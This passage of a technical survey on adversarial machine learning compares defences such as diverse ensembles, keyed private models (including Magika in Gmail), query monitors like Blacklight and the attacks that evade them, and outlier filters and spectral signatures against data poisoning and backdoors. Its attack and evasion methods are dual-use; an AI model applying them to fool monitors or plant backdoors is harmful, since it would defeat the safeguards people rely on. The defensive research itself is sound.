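The theorems in *TRS* imply that dissimilar gradients protect models only if the models are also smooth, and its training method penalises both properties. For each pair of members, it adds

*λ*₁ × |cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ)| + *λ*₂ × max over nearby inputs of (‖*g*ₐ‖ + ‖*g*ᵦ‖)

TRS penalises the absolute value of the cosine between the models' gradients, so it favours perpendicular gradients. Diversity Training rewards a cosine of −1, where the gradients are exactly opposed and a change that makes one model worse makes the other better. TRS's second term penalises the steepest gradient near each training image, not just the gradient at the image itself. Finding it takes a lot of computation, and each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took nearly four times as long as with DVERGE.

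On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks trained with TRS kept 66 per cent accuracy under transferred attacks of size 0.03, compared with 50 per cent for DVERGE. On unaltered images, TRS was less accurate, with 87 per cent against DVERGE's 92. Under a white-box attack of 1,000 steps, TRS scored 50 per cent at size 0.01 and DVERGE 36. At 0.02, they scored 14.5 and 9 per cent. Judged by a single-step attack at 0.02, ADP would look stronger than TRS, with 59 per cent accuracy against 44, but longer attacks of the same size left ADP with almost none.

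Smoothness accounts for most of the white-box gain. Under a 50-step attack with a perturbation limit of 0.02, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients had zero accuracy, one trained only for smoothness had 13.8 per cent, and one trained for both had 15.1 per cent. Dissimilar gradients contributed more under another attack, which weighs the size of the perturbation against its effect instead of fixing a limit. Accuracy under that attack was 43 per cent with smoothness alone and 58 per cent with both. Adding TRS to adversarial training helped only slightly. At the 0.02 limit, the combination still correctly classified 76.6 per cent of the images it had got right before the attack, compared with 76.1 per cent for adversarial training alone.

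### Once the attacker has every member

An ensemble of *K* models that averages their outputs computes

*F*(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σ *f*ₖ(*x*)

An ensemble is one function with one output and one input gradient. An attacker who has all the members can treat them as branches of a single network and search for inputs that make the combined output wrong. The attacker therefore does not need an alteration prepared on one member to transfer to another.

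Diversity can still make the search harder, but in the first-order approximation the gain is modest. Suppose each member's gradient has length *G*, all the gradients are perpendicular, and the alteration may have a Euclidean length of at most *ε*. An attacker who wants to raise every member's loss equally has to divide the alteration among *K* directions, and each loss then rises by

*ε* × *G* / √*K*

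With four perfectly diverse models, the attacker therefore has to make an alteration twice as large as with one model, and with nine, three times as large. The protection grows only with the square root of *K*, while the computation needed to run the ensemble grows in proportion to *K*.

Even this gain can disappear when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as it did in most of the tests above. If one network looks only at the left half of a picture and another only at the right half, their gradients are perpendicular, so a penalty on alignment would be fully satisfied. But the attacker can still change every pixel by the full amount and do as much damage to each network as if attacking it alone.

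*Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested two defences whose components were meant to complement one another and a third that combined three unrelated detectors. An adaptive attacker defeated all three defences with small changes to the inputs.

The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked included two more ensembles. EMPIR combines networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision, on the theory that rounding changes which alterations work. The other uses error-correcting codes. It gives each class a string of bits and trains the members to predict different bits, so that a few wrong bits need not change the answer. Both are among several complicated defences in the thirteen that fail once the attacker defeats one or two important parts. Their attacks reduced most of the thirteen to the accuracy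 of a baseline model.

The more recent *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024) combines predictions from several layers of one network, each based on the image at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced changes that looked to people like the attacker's target class, which suggested that the model used meaningful features. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang and colleagues showed that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions masked its gradients. Standard adaptive attacks then removed most of its claimed robustness.

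Adversarial training held up best in these comparisons. Three adversarially trained networks kept 48 per cent accuracy under the white-box attack that left eight DVERGE networks with 11 per cent, although the adversarially trained networks were 14 points less accurate on unaltered images. If a defender can keep the parameters secret, DVERGE offers a real choice between accuracy under attack and accuracy on unaltered images. Such a defender could also consider PubDef, which protects a single model against attacks transferred from public surrogates and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

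### Choosing a member at random

Some ensembles pick one member at random for each input instead of averaging. If the defence uses member *k* with probability *p*ₖ, its expected accuracy on an altered image is the sum of *p*ₖ over the members that still classify the image correctly. An attacker who fools only one of four equally likely members therefore succeeds a quarter of the time, or after four attempts on average if they can resubmit the same image. Averaging the four members' outputs might have corrected that one error every time.

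Choosing members at random also makes a defence harder to test. The usual adaptive attack follows an estimate of the gradient averaged over the random choices. If two members have opposed gradients, the average is close to zero and the attack makes little progress, even though following either member's own gradient would have fooled that member. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that such tests can give a false sense of security. Using an attack suited to random selection, they found randomised ensembles more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models.

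This problem matters for *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025). *DRIFT* puts four small trainable filters in front of an existing image classifier and sends each input through one of them, chosen at random. Training rewards correct answers on ordinary images and on images altered to fool the bare classifier. It also penalises the squared cosine between different filters' gradients, to drive those gradients apart. The classifier doesn't have to be retrained, and the filters add almost nothing to the running time.

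Guesmi and Shafique support the design with a bound on how often an attack on filter *i* succeeds on filter *j*:

success probability ≤ *C* × *ε* × *G* × cos²(*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ)

where *C* is a constant and *G* limits the size of the gradients. The bound can't be right as it stands. It implies that when two gradients are perpendicular at an image, no alteration prepared on one filter can ever fool the other, however large it is. A first-order argument says nothing about what happens further from the image, which is why the bounds in *TRS* include a term for smoothness.

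On ImageNet, DRIFT's accuracy on unaltered images was 80 to 85 per cent. With changes to pixel values limited to 4 levels out of 255, it kept 74 to 77 per cent accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when the attacker did not know about the filters. In two adaptive tests, the attacker used the average gradient over random choices of filter. Across the four classifiers, accuracy under a multi-step attack was 48 to 57 per cent in one test and 54 to 64 per cent in the other.

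The paper emphasises the second, higher set of figures, but they come from a weaker attack, in which the attacker replaces each filter's gradient with a crude approximation. Testers developed this technique for components that have no usable gradient. DRIFT's filters have gradients, so the approximation only discards information.

The first set is also too high. It comes from an attacker who drew just five random filters at each step to estimate the average. In a separate experiment on one classifier, Guesmi and Shafique varied that number:

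| Limit on the alteration | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 |
| 8 levels | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so even the last column is an upper limit on the defence's robustness to this kind of attack. The test set may have had only 189 images, since many of the published percentages match multiples of 1/189 to two decimal places, including DRIFT's 84.66 per cent on unaltered images with one classifier. With 189 images, a result near 50 per cent would have a standard error of about 3.6 points.

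Removing the penalties on gradient similarity lowered adaptive accuracy on one classifier from 54 to 4 per cent, but hardly changed accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the filters. This could mean that the penalties made the filters fail on different alterations, or that they merely made the average gradient a poor guide, as in Dbouk and Shanbhag's analysis. The researchers checked that the gradients were neither vanishing nor inaccurate, which rules out some forms of masking, but a gradient can be accurate for the average and still not lead to alterations that fool a particular filter.

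The paper's table of transfer between filters leaves blank each filter's accuracy under an attack prepared on that same filter, which is the most informative of the missing figures. When the attacker had used a different filter, accuracy stayed above 70 per cent with the ViT-B/16 classifier. With Inception-v3 it fell as low as 42.5 per cent, from 81 per cent on unaltered images, so some alterations evidently did transfer. All of these results come from DRIFT's designers, and in their experiment on ViT-B/16, increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 removed a third of the accuracy at a limit of 4 levels.

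### Disagreement as an alarm

An ensemble can also flag an input when its members disagree, and leave the decision to a person or a slower system. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggested using misaligned gradients this way, citing earlier work that trained ensembles to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Pang and colleagues tested the idea with ADP, using their diversity measure to separate 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 1,000 adversarial ones. They reported that it worked even when the alterations were so large that the ensemble misclassified nearly all the adversarial images.

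The alarm works only if an attack leaves the members with different answers. That is plausible when the attacker tries only to make the ensemble wrong, as in Pang and colleagues' test. An adaptive attacker can also look for an input that every member assigns to the same wrong class. The alarm can't distinguish such an input from an easy one, because the members agree on both.

Requiring all members to agree makes the attack harder, because the attacker must fool every member instead of a majority. With five perfectly diverse members, the first-order formula has √5 in place of √3, so the alteration has to be about 29 per cent larger. The increase would be smaller for a less diverse ensemble.

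The alarm also goes off on ordinary images. In Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble, one member had an error rate of 9.9 per cent and the ensemble 6.6 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 3.3 per cent of ordinary images. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, an alarm that responds to every such disagreement would produce at least 330 false alarms for each real one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker cause more disagreement without being detected.

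One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017 works similarly but uses a single network. It runs the network many times with different units randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It was the most effective of the ten, but an attacker who knew about it could find adversarial examples on which the answers varied little.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Suppose a system accepts an image *x* (raises no alarm) and labels it correctly, and for every alteration of *x* up to size *ε* it either raises an alarm or still gives the correct label. One can use this system to build a classifier that resists alterations up to *ε*/2 without any alarm. Given a possibly altered image, the classifier searches all images within *ε*/2 of it for one the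 system accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always finds an image the system accepts, because the system accepts the original *x*, which is within *ε*/2 of the altered image. Any image the search finds is also within *ε*/2 of the altered image, and therefore within *ε* of *x*, so the system must have labelled it correctly. A perfect detector for changes of 8 levels would thus yield a classifier that withstands every change of 4 levels.

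The search would take far too long to run, so the proof doesn't turn a detector into a practical classifier, and efficient detection may still be easier than efficient classification. The proof is mainly useful for checking published results. Tramèr applied it to 13 detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built.

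## Keeping the deployed model unlike the public one

A defender who deploys a single model can make it differ in some secret way from the models attackers can obtain, whether the defender published those models or the attackers found or trained them as surrogates. Attacks prepared on those models should then fail on the deployed one.

*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) limits the goal of this defence to making a published model no more useful to attackers than a surrogate they could have trained themselves. A developer could achieve this by building the public model separately, with different data, code and architecture, but that would double the work and probably make the public model less accurate.

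### Secret keys and secret designs

The secret can be a design choice, such as the architecture, or a key, which is a random number that selects one of very many versions of a publicly known method. Carlini and colleagues' rule is that a secret must be easy to replace, which favours keys over designs, though replacing a key is not always easy. The defence in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambles images with a key before classifying them, and changing the key means retraining the model.

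Defenders can also count the possible keys. In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), the key sets the order of the *n* pixels in each block of an image, which gives *n*! possible keys, or about 21 trillion (44 bits) for a 16-pixel block. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) sets a much higher standard, that the key should contain at least as much randomness as the input. But the number of keys measures only how hard it is to guess the right one. An attacker may not need the right key if a model with a different key, or none, has similar weaknesses.

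The value of a secret design is harder to estimate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* estimated it for one design choice, whether the deployed model has any defence against adversarial examples. It compared a defender who reveals this choice with one who keeps it secret and may choose at random, using nine attacks on each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Revealing the choice lowered accuracy under attack by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in 11 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could pick the best of the nine attacks, revealing it made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by 0.18 points on ImageNet. Secrecy helped so little partly because attackers can guess the choice. Even with secrecy, the defender's best strategy on ImageNet was to use a defended model 88 per cent of the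 time.

### Magika's role in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of defence in Gmail, which checks attachments for malware in stages. A fast check first looks for signs of known malware. File-type detectors then send the attachment to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive.

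One of the detectors is Magika, a neural network that Google released as open source. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and chooses among 113 file types. Google reported that Magika identified file types 12 per cent better than the company's earlier rules and let specialised scanners check 11 per cent more files.

An attacker who can fool Magika may not have to fool the right malware scanner, because the file goes to a scanner designed for a different file type. Magika's developers had said they did not design it to withstand attacks, but Gmail relied on it for some file types because it was accurate.

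Gmail also used the exact parameters that Google had published, so anyone could download a copy of the deployed model and carry out a white-box attack. Changing five bytes in each file was enough to make Magika misidentify 90 per cent of 1,130 test files. For seven common formats, changing 13 bytes achieved the same success rate while keeping the files working. With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through the whole system to their own account, and Gmail delivered it.

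### Differences that attackers could reproduce

Nasr and colleagues then tested several ways of making a private version of Magika. They assumed that attackers knew the defence and the training method, had similar data and could train many surrogates, but did not have the deployed model's parameters or secrets.

The simplest remedy was to retrain the model with another random seed. Attacks prepared on one surrogate then succeeded only 35 per cent of the time with ten altered bytes. But models trained with different seeds share many of the same weaknesses, so attackers could train several surrogates and look for alterations that fooled them all. One extra surrogate helped considerably, and many made the attack almost as effective as one prepared on the target itself.

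Giving the private model a different architecture also made attacks from a single surrogate less successful. Attackers did better when they trained surrogates with various architectures, although this did not guarantee success.

The researchers next changed which parts of a file the model reads, moving each part by up to a few hundred bytes and keeping the positions secret. This greatly reduced the transfer of attacks from a single surrogate. However, attackers who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with guessed positions raised their success rate above 90 per cent, because the secret had too few possible values. Those who could also query the deployed model used its answers to narrow down the positions and needed less computation.

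Adversarial training was worse for ordinary users. The researchers trained the private model on files altered to fool the public one. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99 to 97 per cent when training included changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90 per cent with changes of up to 15. Once attackers changed more bytes than the training had covered, nearly all attacks succeeded. Attackers could also train their own surrogates in the same way.

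### Training the gradients apart

Hong and colleagues proposed *similarity unpairing*, which makes the difference between the public and private models part of training. They studied companies that run a large model on their servers and release a smaller version for phones. Without a released model, attackers used an average of about 3,050 queries per image against a CIFAR-10 server model and fooled it 28 per cent of the time. With a version compressed to 8-bit numbers, they used 14 queries and always succeeded. With a separately trained network of the same architecture, they used 864 queries and succeeded 82 per cent of the time.

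The small models from Amazon's SageMaker Edge were functionally identical to the server models, and attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. Google's AutoML gave attackers little or no advantage, partly because its file format prevented them from computing exact gradients.

Hong and colleagues compared the models' outputs, internal values and input gradients, and found that the similarity of the gradients best predicted how useful a released model was to attackers. Similarity unpairing therefore fine-tunes the public model to minimise

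classification loss + *λ* × cos(*g*₁, *g*₂)

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the input gradients of the public and private models, and *λ* sets how strongly training pushes them apart. The private model does not change, so it keeps its accuracy. In the table, the transfer column gives the accuracy lost under a transferred attack as a percentage of the accuracy lost under a white-box attack.

| Released model | Accuracy (%) | Transfer (%) | Queries per image | Success with queries (%) |
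|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full size, no unpairing | 92 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, full size, unpaired | 91 | 9 | 3,412 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit, unpaired | 91 | 31 | 1,132 | 74 |
| ImageNet, 8-bit, unpaired | 73 | 91 | 240 | 97 |

The best result is for a full-size model, which would be too large for a phone. It also overstates the protection, because attackers succeeded 15 per cent of the time using the unpaired model but 28 per cent without using any released model. The method protected the compressed ImageNet model much less, though the researchers thought longer training or a higher learning rate might help. Strengthening the unpairing by making *λ* ten times as large reduced the full-size CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 72 per cent and raised transfer to 86 per cent.

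Nasr and colleagues tested the method on Magika against attackers who could train unpaired surrogates of their own. The method hardly affected the public model's accuracy, and it weakened attacks that used only that model. However, unpairing separates the private model only from that one public model, and as attackers added surrogates, they needed to change far fewer bytes to reach a 90 per cent success rate.

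### Scrambling the input with a key

Nasr and colleagues scrambled the private model's input with a secret key, using one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. They did this to give the model far more possible versions than attackers could cover with surrogates. The defence splits the 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks of 16. In each block, the cipher substitutes each byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them and combines them with the key. The private model is trained on the scrambled bytes and never receives the originals.

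A surrogate with a different key learns different patterns. Changing a byte of the file affects the two models' inputs differently, so a change that pushes one model towards a mistake may not push the other the same way. In the first-order account, this means the two models' gradients are less aligned. Even the shortest AES keys, at 128 bits, allow about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, compared with the few hundred possible positions for each part of the file in the earlier defence.

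The scrambling must be weak for the model to learn anything. In an ordinary AES round, changing one byte changes four bytes of its block, and a second round spreads the change to all 16. With full encryption, nearly identical files would look unrelated. One round had little effect on accuracy, but more rounds reduced it significantly. The defence also scrambles every block in the same way, so the same 16 bytes always produce the same result and the network can learn to recognise it. Making each block also depend on the previous ones reduced accuracy much more. One round is not secure encryption, so the defence relies on attackers never seeing the scrambled bytes, only the model's decisions.

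In the main test, attackers knew the method and trained 512 surrogates with their own keys. They looked for changes that fooled all the surrogates, and with 50 bytes changed they succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Scrambling added less than a microsecond per file. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

The 20 per cent may include some files that the model would have misidentified after almost any large change, since enough random changes can also fool it. The number of altered bytes is also a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. Malware with a thousand altered bytes is still malware if it works, whereas a picture with too many changes no longer looks like the original. For a criminal who sends many files, a success rate of one in five may be enough, although the files would still have to get past Gmail's other checks.

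Nasr and colleagues point out that the defence does not protect against attackers who have both the parameters and the key, or who can query the model a very large number of times. Attacks prepared on unrelated models may still transfer. The researchers also doubt that the method would suit harder tasks. They think it works for Magika because file types have very different byte patterns, which the network can still tell apart after scrambling, whereas subtler patterns might not survive.

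### Keyed defences for images

Evidence from images supports that doubt. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, used a key to reorder the colour values within small blocks of ImageNet pictures, and retrained the first and last layers of a public network on the scrambled pictures. Accuracy on images that had not been attacked fell from 80 to 72 per cent. Accuracy was 65 per cent under attacks prepared on the original public network, and 71 per cent under attacks from a surrogate with a guessed key.

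Each block had 147 values, which can be arranged in about 2⁸⁵⁰ ways, so attackers cannot realistically guess the right order, but they may not have to. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) tested the pixel-shuffling defence from *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* against an attacker with the model's parameters and training data but not the key. The defence relied on such an attacker being unable to usefully approximate the model. The researchers learned a substitute for the secret step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97 per cent to zero. This result does not apply directly to Gmail, which keeps its parameters secret as well as its key, but it suggests that a secret key may not be enough if the parameters leak.

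Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence that was harder to break. For each image, a small network learns to reproduce its colours, starting from random parameters set by a 64-bit key. The classifier takes the small network's internal values as input instead of the image. It was 93 per cent accurate with the right key and at most 57 per cent accurate with any of 100,000 random keys. The table gives its accuracy when attackers could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

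| Attack prepared on | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary model | 82 |
| Ten surrogates with guessed keys | 76 |
| A single adversarially trained model | 39 |
| All 23 surrogates | 37 |
| The defended model with a learned substitute for the secret step | 35 |

Testing the defence only against an ordinary surrogate would have made it look more than twice as robust as it was. In both image studies, the most damaging surrogate had no key. The main test of the Gmail defence used only surrogates with guessed keys, so a transfer attack may be able to do more damage than the 20 per cent figure indicates.

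### Attackers who query the deployed model

Attackers can still query a deployed model that secretly differs from the public one and learn from its answers. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking the keyed version of Magika directly worked better than transfer. Direct attacks often need thousands of queries, so a defender can limit queries or look for suspicious patterns in them. Keeping the models different makes both measures more useful, because attackers with a similar public model needed only 14 queries in Hong and colleagues' experiments, which would hardly stand out.

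Limiting the number of queries per account does little against an attacker with many accounts. Blacklight, a monitoring system from 2022, compares the content of queries across all accounts and rejects any that are too similar to earlier ones. OARS, an attack method from 2023, evaded it by using the rejections to guide its choice of queries.

In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues built attacks and a monitor that both improve by trial and error. The monitor answers suspicious queries with the model's second-ranked class instead of rejecting them, so attackers get no clear sign that they have been detected.

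The researchers tested two existing attacks on CIFAR-10, one that searches partly at random and one that estimates the direction in which to change the image. Each had 5,000 queries to make the model give a chosen wrong answer while keeping the alteration below a set size. A "fixed" attack or monitor used standard settings, while an "adaptive" one learned its settings by playing against the other side. The table gives success rates in per cent.

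| Monitor | Attack | Random search | Estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | 5 | 100 |
| None | Adaptive | 100 | 100 |
| Blacklight | Fixed | 0 | 15 |
| Blacklight | OARS | 1 | 50 |
| Blacklight | Adaptive | 98 | 78 |
| New monitor, fixed | Fixed | 0 | 7 |
| New monitor, fixed | Adaptive | 93 | 85 |
| New monitor, adaptive | Fixed | 0 | 0 |
| New monitor, already trained | Adaptive, trained against it | 30 | 2 |
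| New monitor, retrained against that attack | Already trained | 0 | 0 |

The fixed version of the new monitor stopped nearly all fixed attacks but few adaptive ones, and an adaptive version recovered most of the lost protection. When attacker and defender learned at the same time, the results varied between runs. The two attacks succeeded 5 and 23 per cent of the time in the attacker's best runs, and 0 and 1 per cent in the defender's best runs. On handwritten digits, the attacker's highest success rate was 36 per cent. Adversarial training of the underlying model made attacks somewhat harder but was no substitute for monitoring.

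On CIFAR-10, the monitor lowered accuracy on ordinary queries by less than half a percentage point. But real users may send nearly identical inputs innocently. For example, a company might email the same attachment to thousands of customers. If such a monitor protected a file-type detector, each false alarm could send a legitimate file to the wrong scanner. The experiments also tested only one attack at a time, although Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think their monitor could easily be extended to handle several at once. Monitoring queries cannot expose a pure transfer attack in advance, because the attacker sends the target nothing until the finished input is ready.

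## Finding poisoned data by looking for outliers

Secret keys and query limits protect a model in use, but they don't remove poison already in its training data. In data sanitisation, the defender scores every training example by how unusual it looks, deletes the highest-scoring ones and trains on the rest. This works only if poisoned examples look different from clean ones.

### Anomalous, harmful and malicious examples

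A filter measures whether an example is anomalous (unlike most of the others). The defender wants to know whether it is harmful (makes the trained model worse) or malicious (planted to do damage). An example can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A photograph of a rare dog breed is an outlier in a collection of pet pictures, but it is genuine, and a model needs such photographs to recognise the breed. If well-meaning annotators label every husky as a wolf, their mistake is harmful but not malicious, and the photographs don't look out of place among the wolves. If an attacker adds three altered emails to a training set of a million, the emails are malicious but may do no harm, and they may also look ordinary.

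Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that many features a model needs to handle new data occur in only a few training examples. Deleting outliers can therefore make a model worse even when nobody has attacked it.

### Five common filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters on two-class problems. Each filter scores an example *x* with label *y*, and the defender deletes the highest-scoring 5 per cent of each class. In the table, *μ*ᵧ is the centre of class *y*, the average of all its examples.

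| Filter | Score | Examples it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | ‖*x* − *μ*ᵧ‖ | Those far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | Absolute value of (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) · (*x* − *μ*ᵧ) | Those far from the centre along the line joining the two centres |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest example | Those with few others close by |
| Training loss | Loss of *x* under a model trained on all the data | Those the model fits badly |
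| Singular values | Length of the part of *x* outside the main directions of variation | Those that do not follow the common patterns |

Distance to the centre weights all features equally, so when there are thousands of them, a large change in one direction barely affects it. Suppose each of 5,000 features typically varies by 1 unit. An ordinary example then lies about √5,000 = 70.7 units from the centre. Moving it 10 units in one direction, ten times the normal variation, increases the distance only to √5,100 = 71.4. The slab filter would detect this change if it lay along the line between the class centres, which is often the most important direction for separating the classes.

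The singular-value filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, then scores each example by how much of it those directions fail to describe. If handwritten digits vary mainly in slant and thickness, for example, those two directions describe most images well. They do not describe a stray dot in one corner, so an image with such a dot gets a high score.

### How much damage a fixed filter allows

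*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates an upper limit on the damage from any attack that adds a given amount of poisoned data. It assumes that the attacker knows the outlier filter and the clean data, but that the poison cannot change what the filter accepts.

Suppose the attacker adds poison equal to a share *ε* of the clean data. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned examples together. Since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean examples alone cannot exceed this total. The total, in turn, cannot exceed what any other parameters *θ* would give, because training has found the minimum. Against a given *θ*, the attacker can do no worse than put all the poison at the accepted example with the highest loss. So for every *θ*,

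clean loss after poisoning ≤ clean loss of *θ* + *ε* × highest loss of *θ* on any example the filter accepts

The defender then looks for the *θ* that minimises the right-hand side. If some *θ* has a clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.15 on every accepted example, poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean data cannot raise the trained model's clean loss above 0.065. Steinhardt and colleagues used a loss that is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the model would misclassify at most 6.5 per cent of the clean examples.

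The limit is approximate because it assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data, and that deleting some clean examples hardly changes the model. The method also requires a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, which excludes neural networks. Calculating the limit requires a clean dataset, so it can be used to assess a filter's design but is not a guarantee for a deployed system.

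For a filter that combined the distance and slab tests and used the true class centres, the upper limit on error even with 30 per cent poison was 7 per cent for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10 per cent for telling dogs from fish. No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4 per cent. Film reviews from IMDB were much easier to attack. With only 3 per cent poison, the error in judging whether a review was positive rose from 12 to 23 per cent. They attribute this to the nearly 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant to the judgement, which give an attacker more ways to poison the data without being filtered out.

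A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. When the researchers did this with 30 per cent poison, the poison moved the centres and the filter accepted examples it should have rejected. Error rose to 40 per cent on the digits and 22 per cent on the dogs and fish. With 5 per cent poison or less, the researchers could still certify both image tasks as safe.

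### Poison fitted to the filters

The attackers in Koh and colleagues' tests could add only 3 per cent poison, but they knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, and designed the poison to get past all five filters. The researchers ran each filter separately and judged each attack by the filter that limited its damage most. The best attack raised the error from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate emails, and from 12 to 29 per cent on the IMDB reviews.

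None of the existing attacks the researchers tried evaded the filters. Even after some adaptation, two older attacks caused at most about 10 per cent error on Enron. A defender who tested only those attacks would have concluded that filtering worked quite well.

The image tasks were again harder to attack, as the 2017 limits had suggested. Error rose from 1 to 8 per cent on dogs and fish, and hardly rose on the ones and sevens. The filter on distance to the centre was essential, because without it the attacker could place poison far enough away to change the model arbitrarily. The slab and training-loss filters each lowered the error by a few percentage points on some tasks. Attacks were equally effective with or without the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters.

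At 3 per cent poison, attacks designed against filters fitted only to clean data did nearly as much harm as attacks that accounted for their own effect on the filters. The attacker therefore did not need to corrupt the filters, and a better estimate of the class centres would not have helped much.

All of these results are for linear classifiers and availability attacks. The filters were also automatic. A person might have spotted some of the poisoned emails, because they were lists of word counts that need not correspond to readable sentences.

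### Harmful together, ordinary one by one

A filter scores each example separately, but a model learns from all of them at once. Three per cent of the 4,137 Enron training emails is about 124. If 124 accidental errors each pull the model's parameters in a random direction, most of the pulls cancel out, leaving a total only about √124 ≈ 11 times as strong as a single pull. If all 124 pull in the same direction, the total is 124 times as strong, even though no single example needs to be extreme.

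Grouping the poison also makes each example look less unusual, because its nearest neighbours are other poisoned examples. Fitting a group reduces the total training loss more than fitting one stray point, so the grouped examples may end up with a low loss. A large enough group can create one of the main directions of variation that the singular-value filter treats as normal. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear models and a filter that accepts a convex region, concentrating the poison need not make it less effective. Outlier detectors are better suited to errors that arise independently than to poison that an attacker can coordinate.

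The researchers doubt that a more accurate picture of clean data would solve the problem. Even when clean data follow a simple bell curve in many dimensions, an attacker can shift their average considerably using only points that look plausible. One difficulty is that the loss on a single example can grow without limit. If training could minimise the number of mistakes directly, an attacker who controlled a share *ε* of the data could raise the error on the training set by at most *ε*/(1 − *ε*), or 3.1 percentage points if 3 per cent of the data were poisoned. But this kind of training is computationally hard in general.

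### What happens when the attacker guesses wrong

Koh and colleagues also tested how well their poison worked when the defender used a training method the attacker had not expected. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped after one pass through the Enron data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters. The training-loss filter greatly reduced the damage, because poison gets past it only by having a low loss under the model the defender actually trains, and the attacker had prepared the poison for a different model.

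Stronger regularisation mostly protected models against poisoning in the experiments by Demontis and colleagues, but with the distance filter tested by Koh and colleagues, it generally made the error worse. Koh and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained model cannot fit both the clean examples and the poison, so it fits some clean examples less well. But stronger regularisation could also help the training-loss filter find the poison, so its overall effect depends on the filter.

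Extra information can make filtering easier. Cretu and colleagues, who introduced the term "data sanitisation" in 2008, used each example's arrival time, assuming that an attack occupies only a short part of a long collection period. Another 2008 method, Reject on Negative Impact, adds each example to a small trusted dataset and rejects it if the resulting model changes significantly. This comes closer to measuring harm than distance-based filtering does, but it still considers examples one at a time.

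### Removing examples with isolated gradients

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) moves the filtering into training. It deals mainly with targeted attacks in which the attacker may alter each training image only slightly. Under this limit, only some of the altered images can have the intended effect. The gradients of these effective images, which give the direction in which each one changes the model's parameters, tend to be far from those of other examples in their class. The method therefore drops examples with isolated gradients as training proceeds.

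The paper reports that this eliminates various attacks while the model still learns from the clean data. A gradient is a better indicator of harm than an image's appearance because it shows how the example would change the model. But a rare, legitimate image may have an isolated gradient too. The method also depends on effective poison being isolated, and the paper notes that attackers have broken distance-based filters by placing poisoned examples close together.

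### Looking for backdoors inside the network

To plant a backdoor, an attacker might add a grey pixel to pictures of planes and label them as birds. The pixel hardly changes the picture, so a filter that compares raw images can easily miss it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead examines each image's representation, the list of values it produces in one of the later layers of a trained network. The pixel alone is enough to predict the false label, so training strengthens its signal, and poisoned images can stand out in their representations even when their pixels look normal.

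*Activation clustering*, an early method based on this observation, divides the representations of each class into groups and removes a group if it seems to be separate from the rest. *Spectral signatures*, the method that Tran and colleagues proposed, works in five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute every example's representation *R*(*x*ᵢ) and their average *R̄*.
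3. Find the direction *v* in which the representations vary most around that average.
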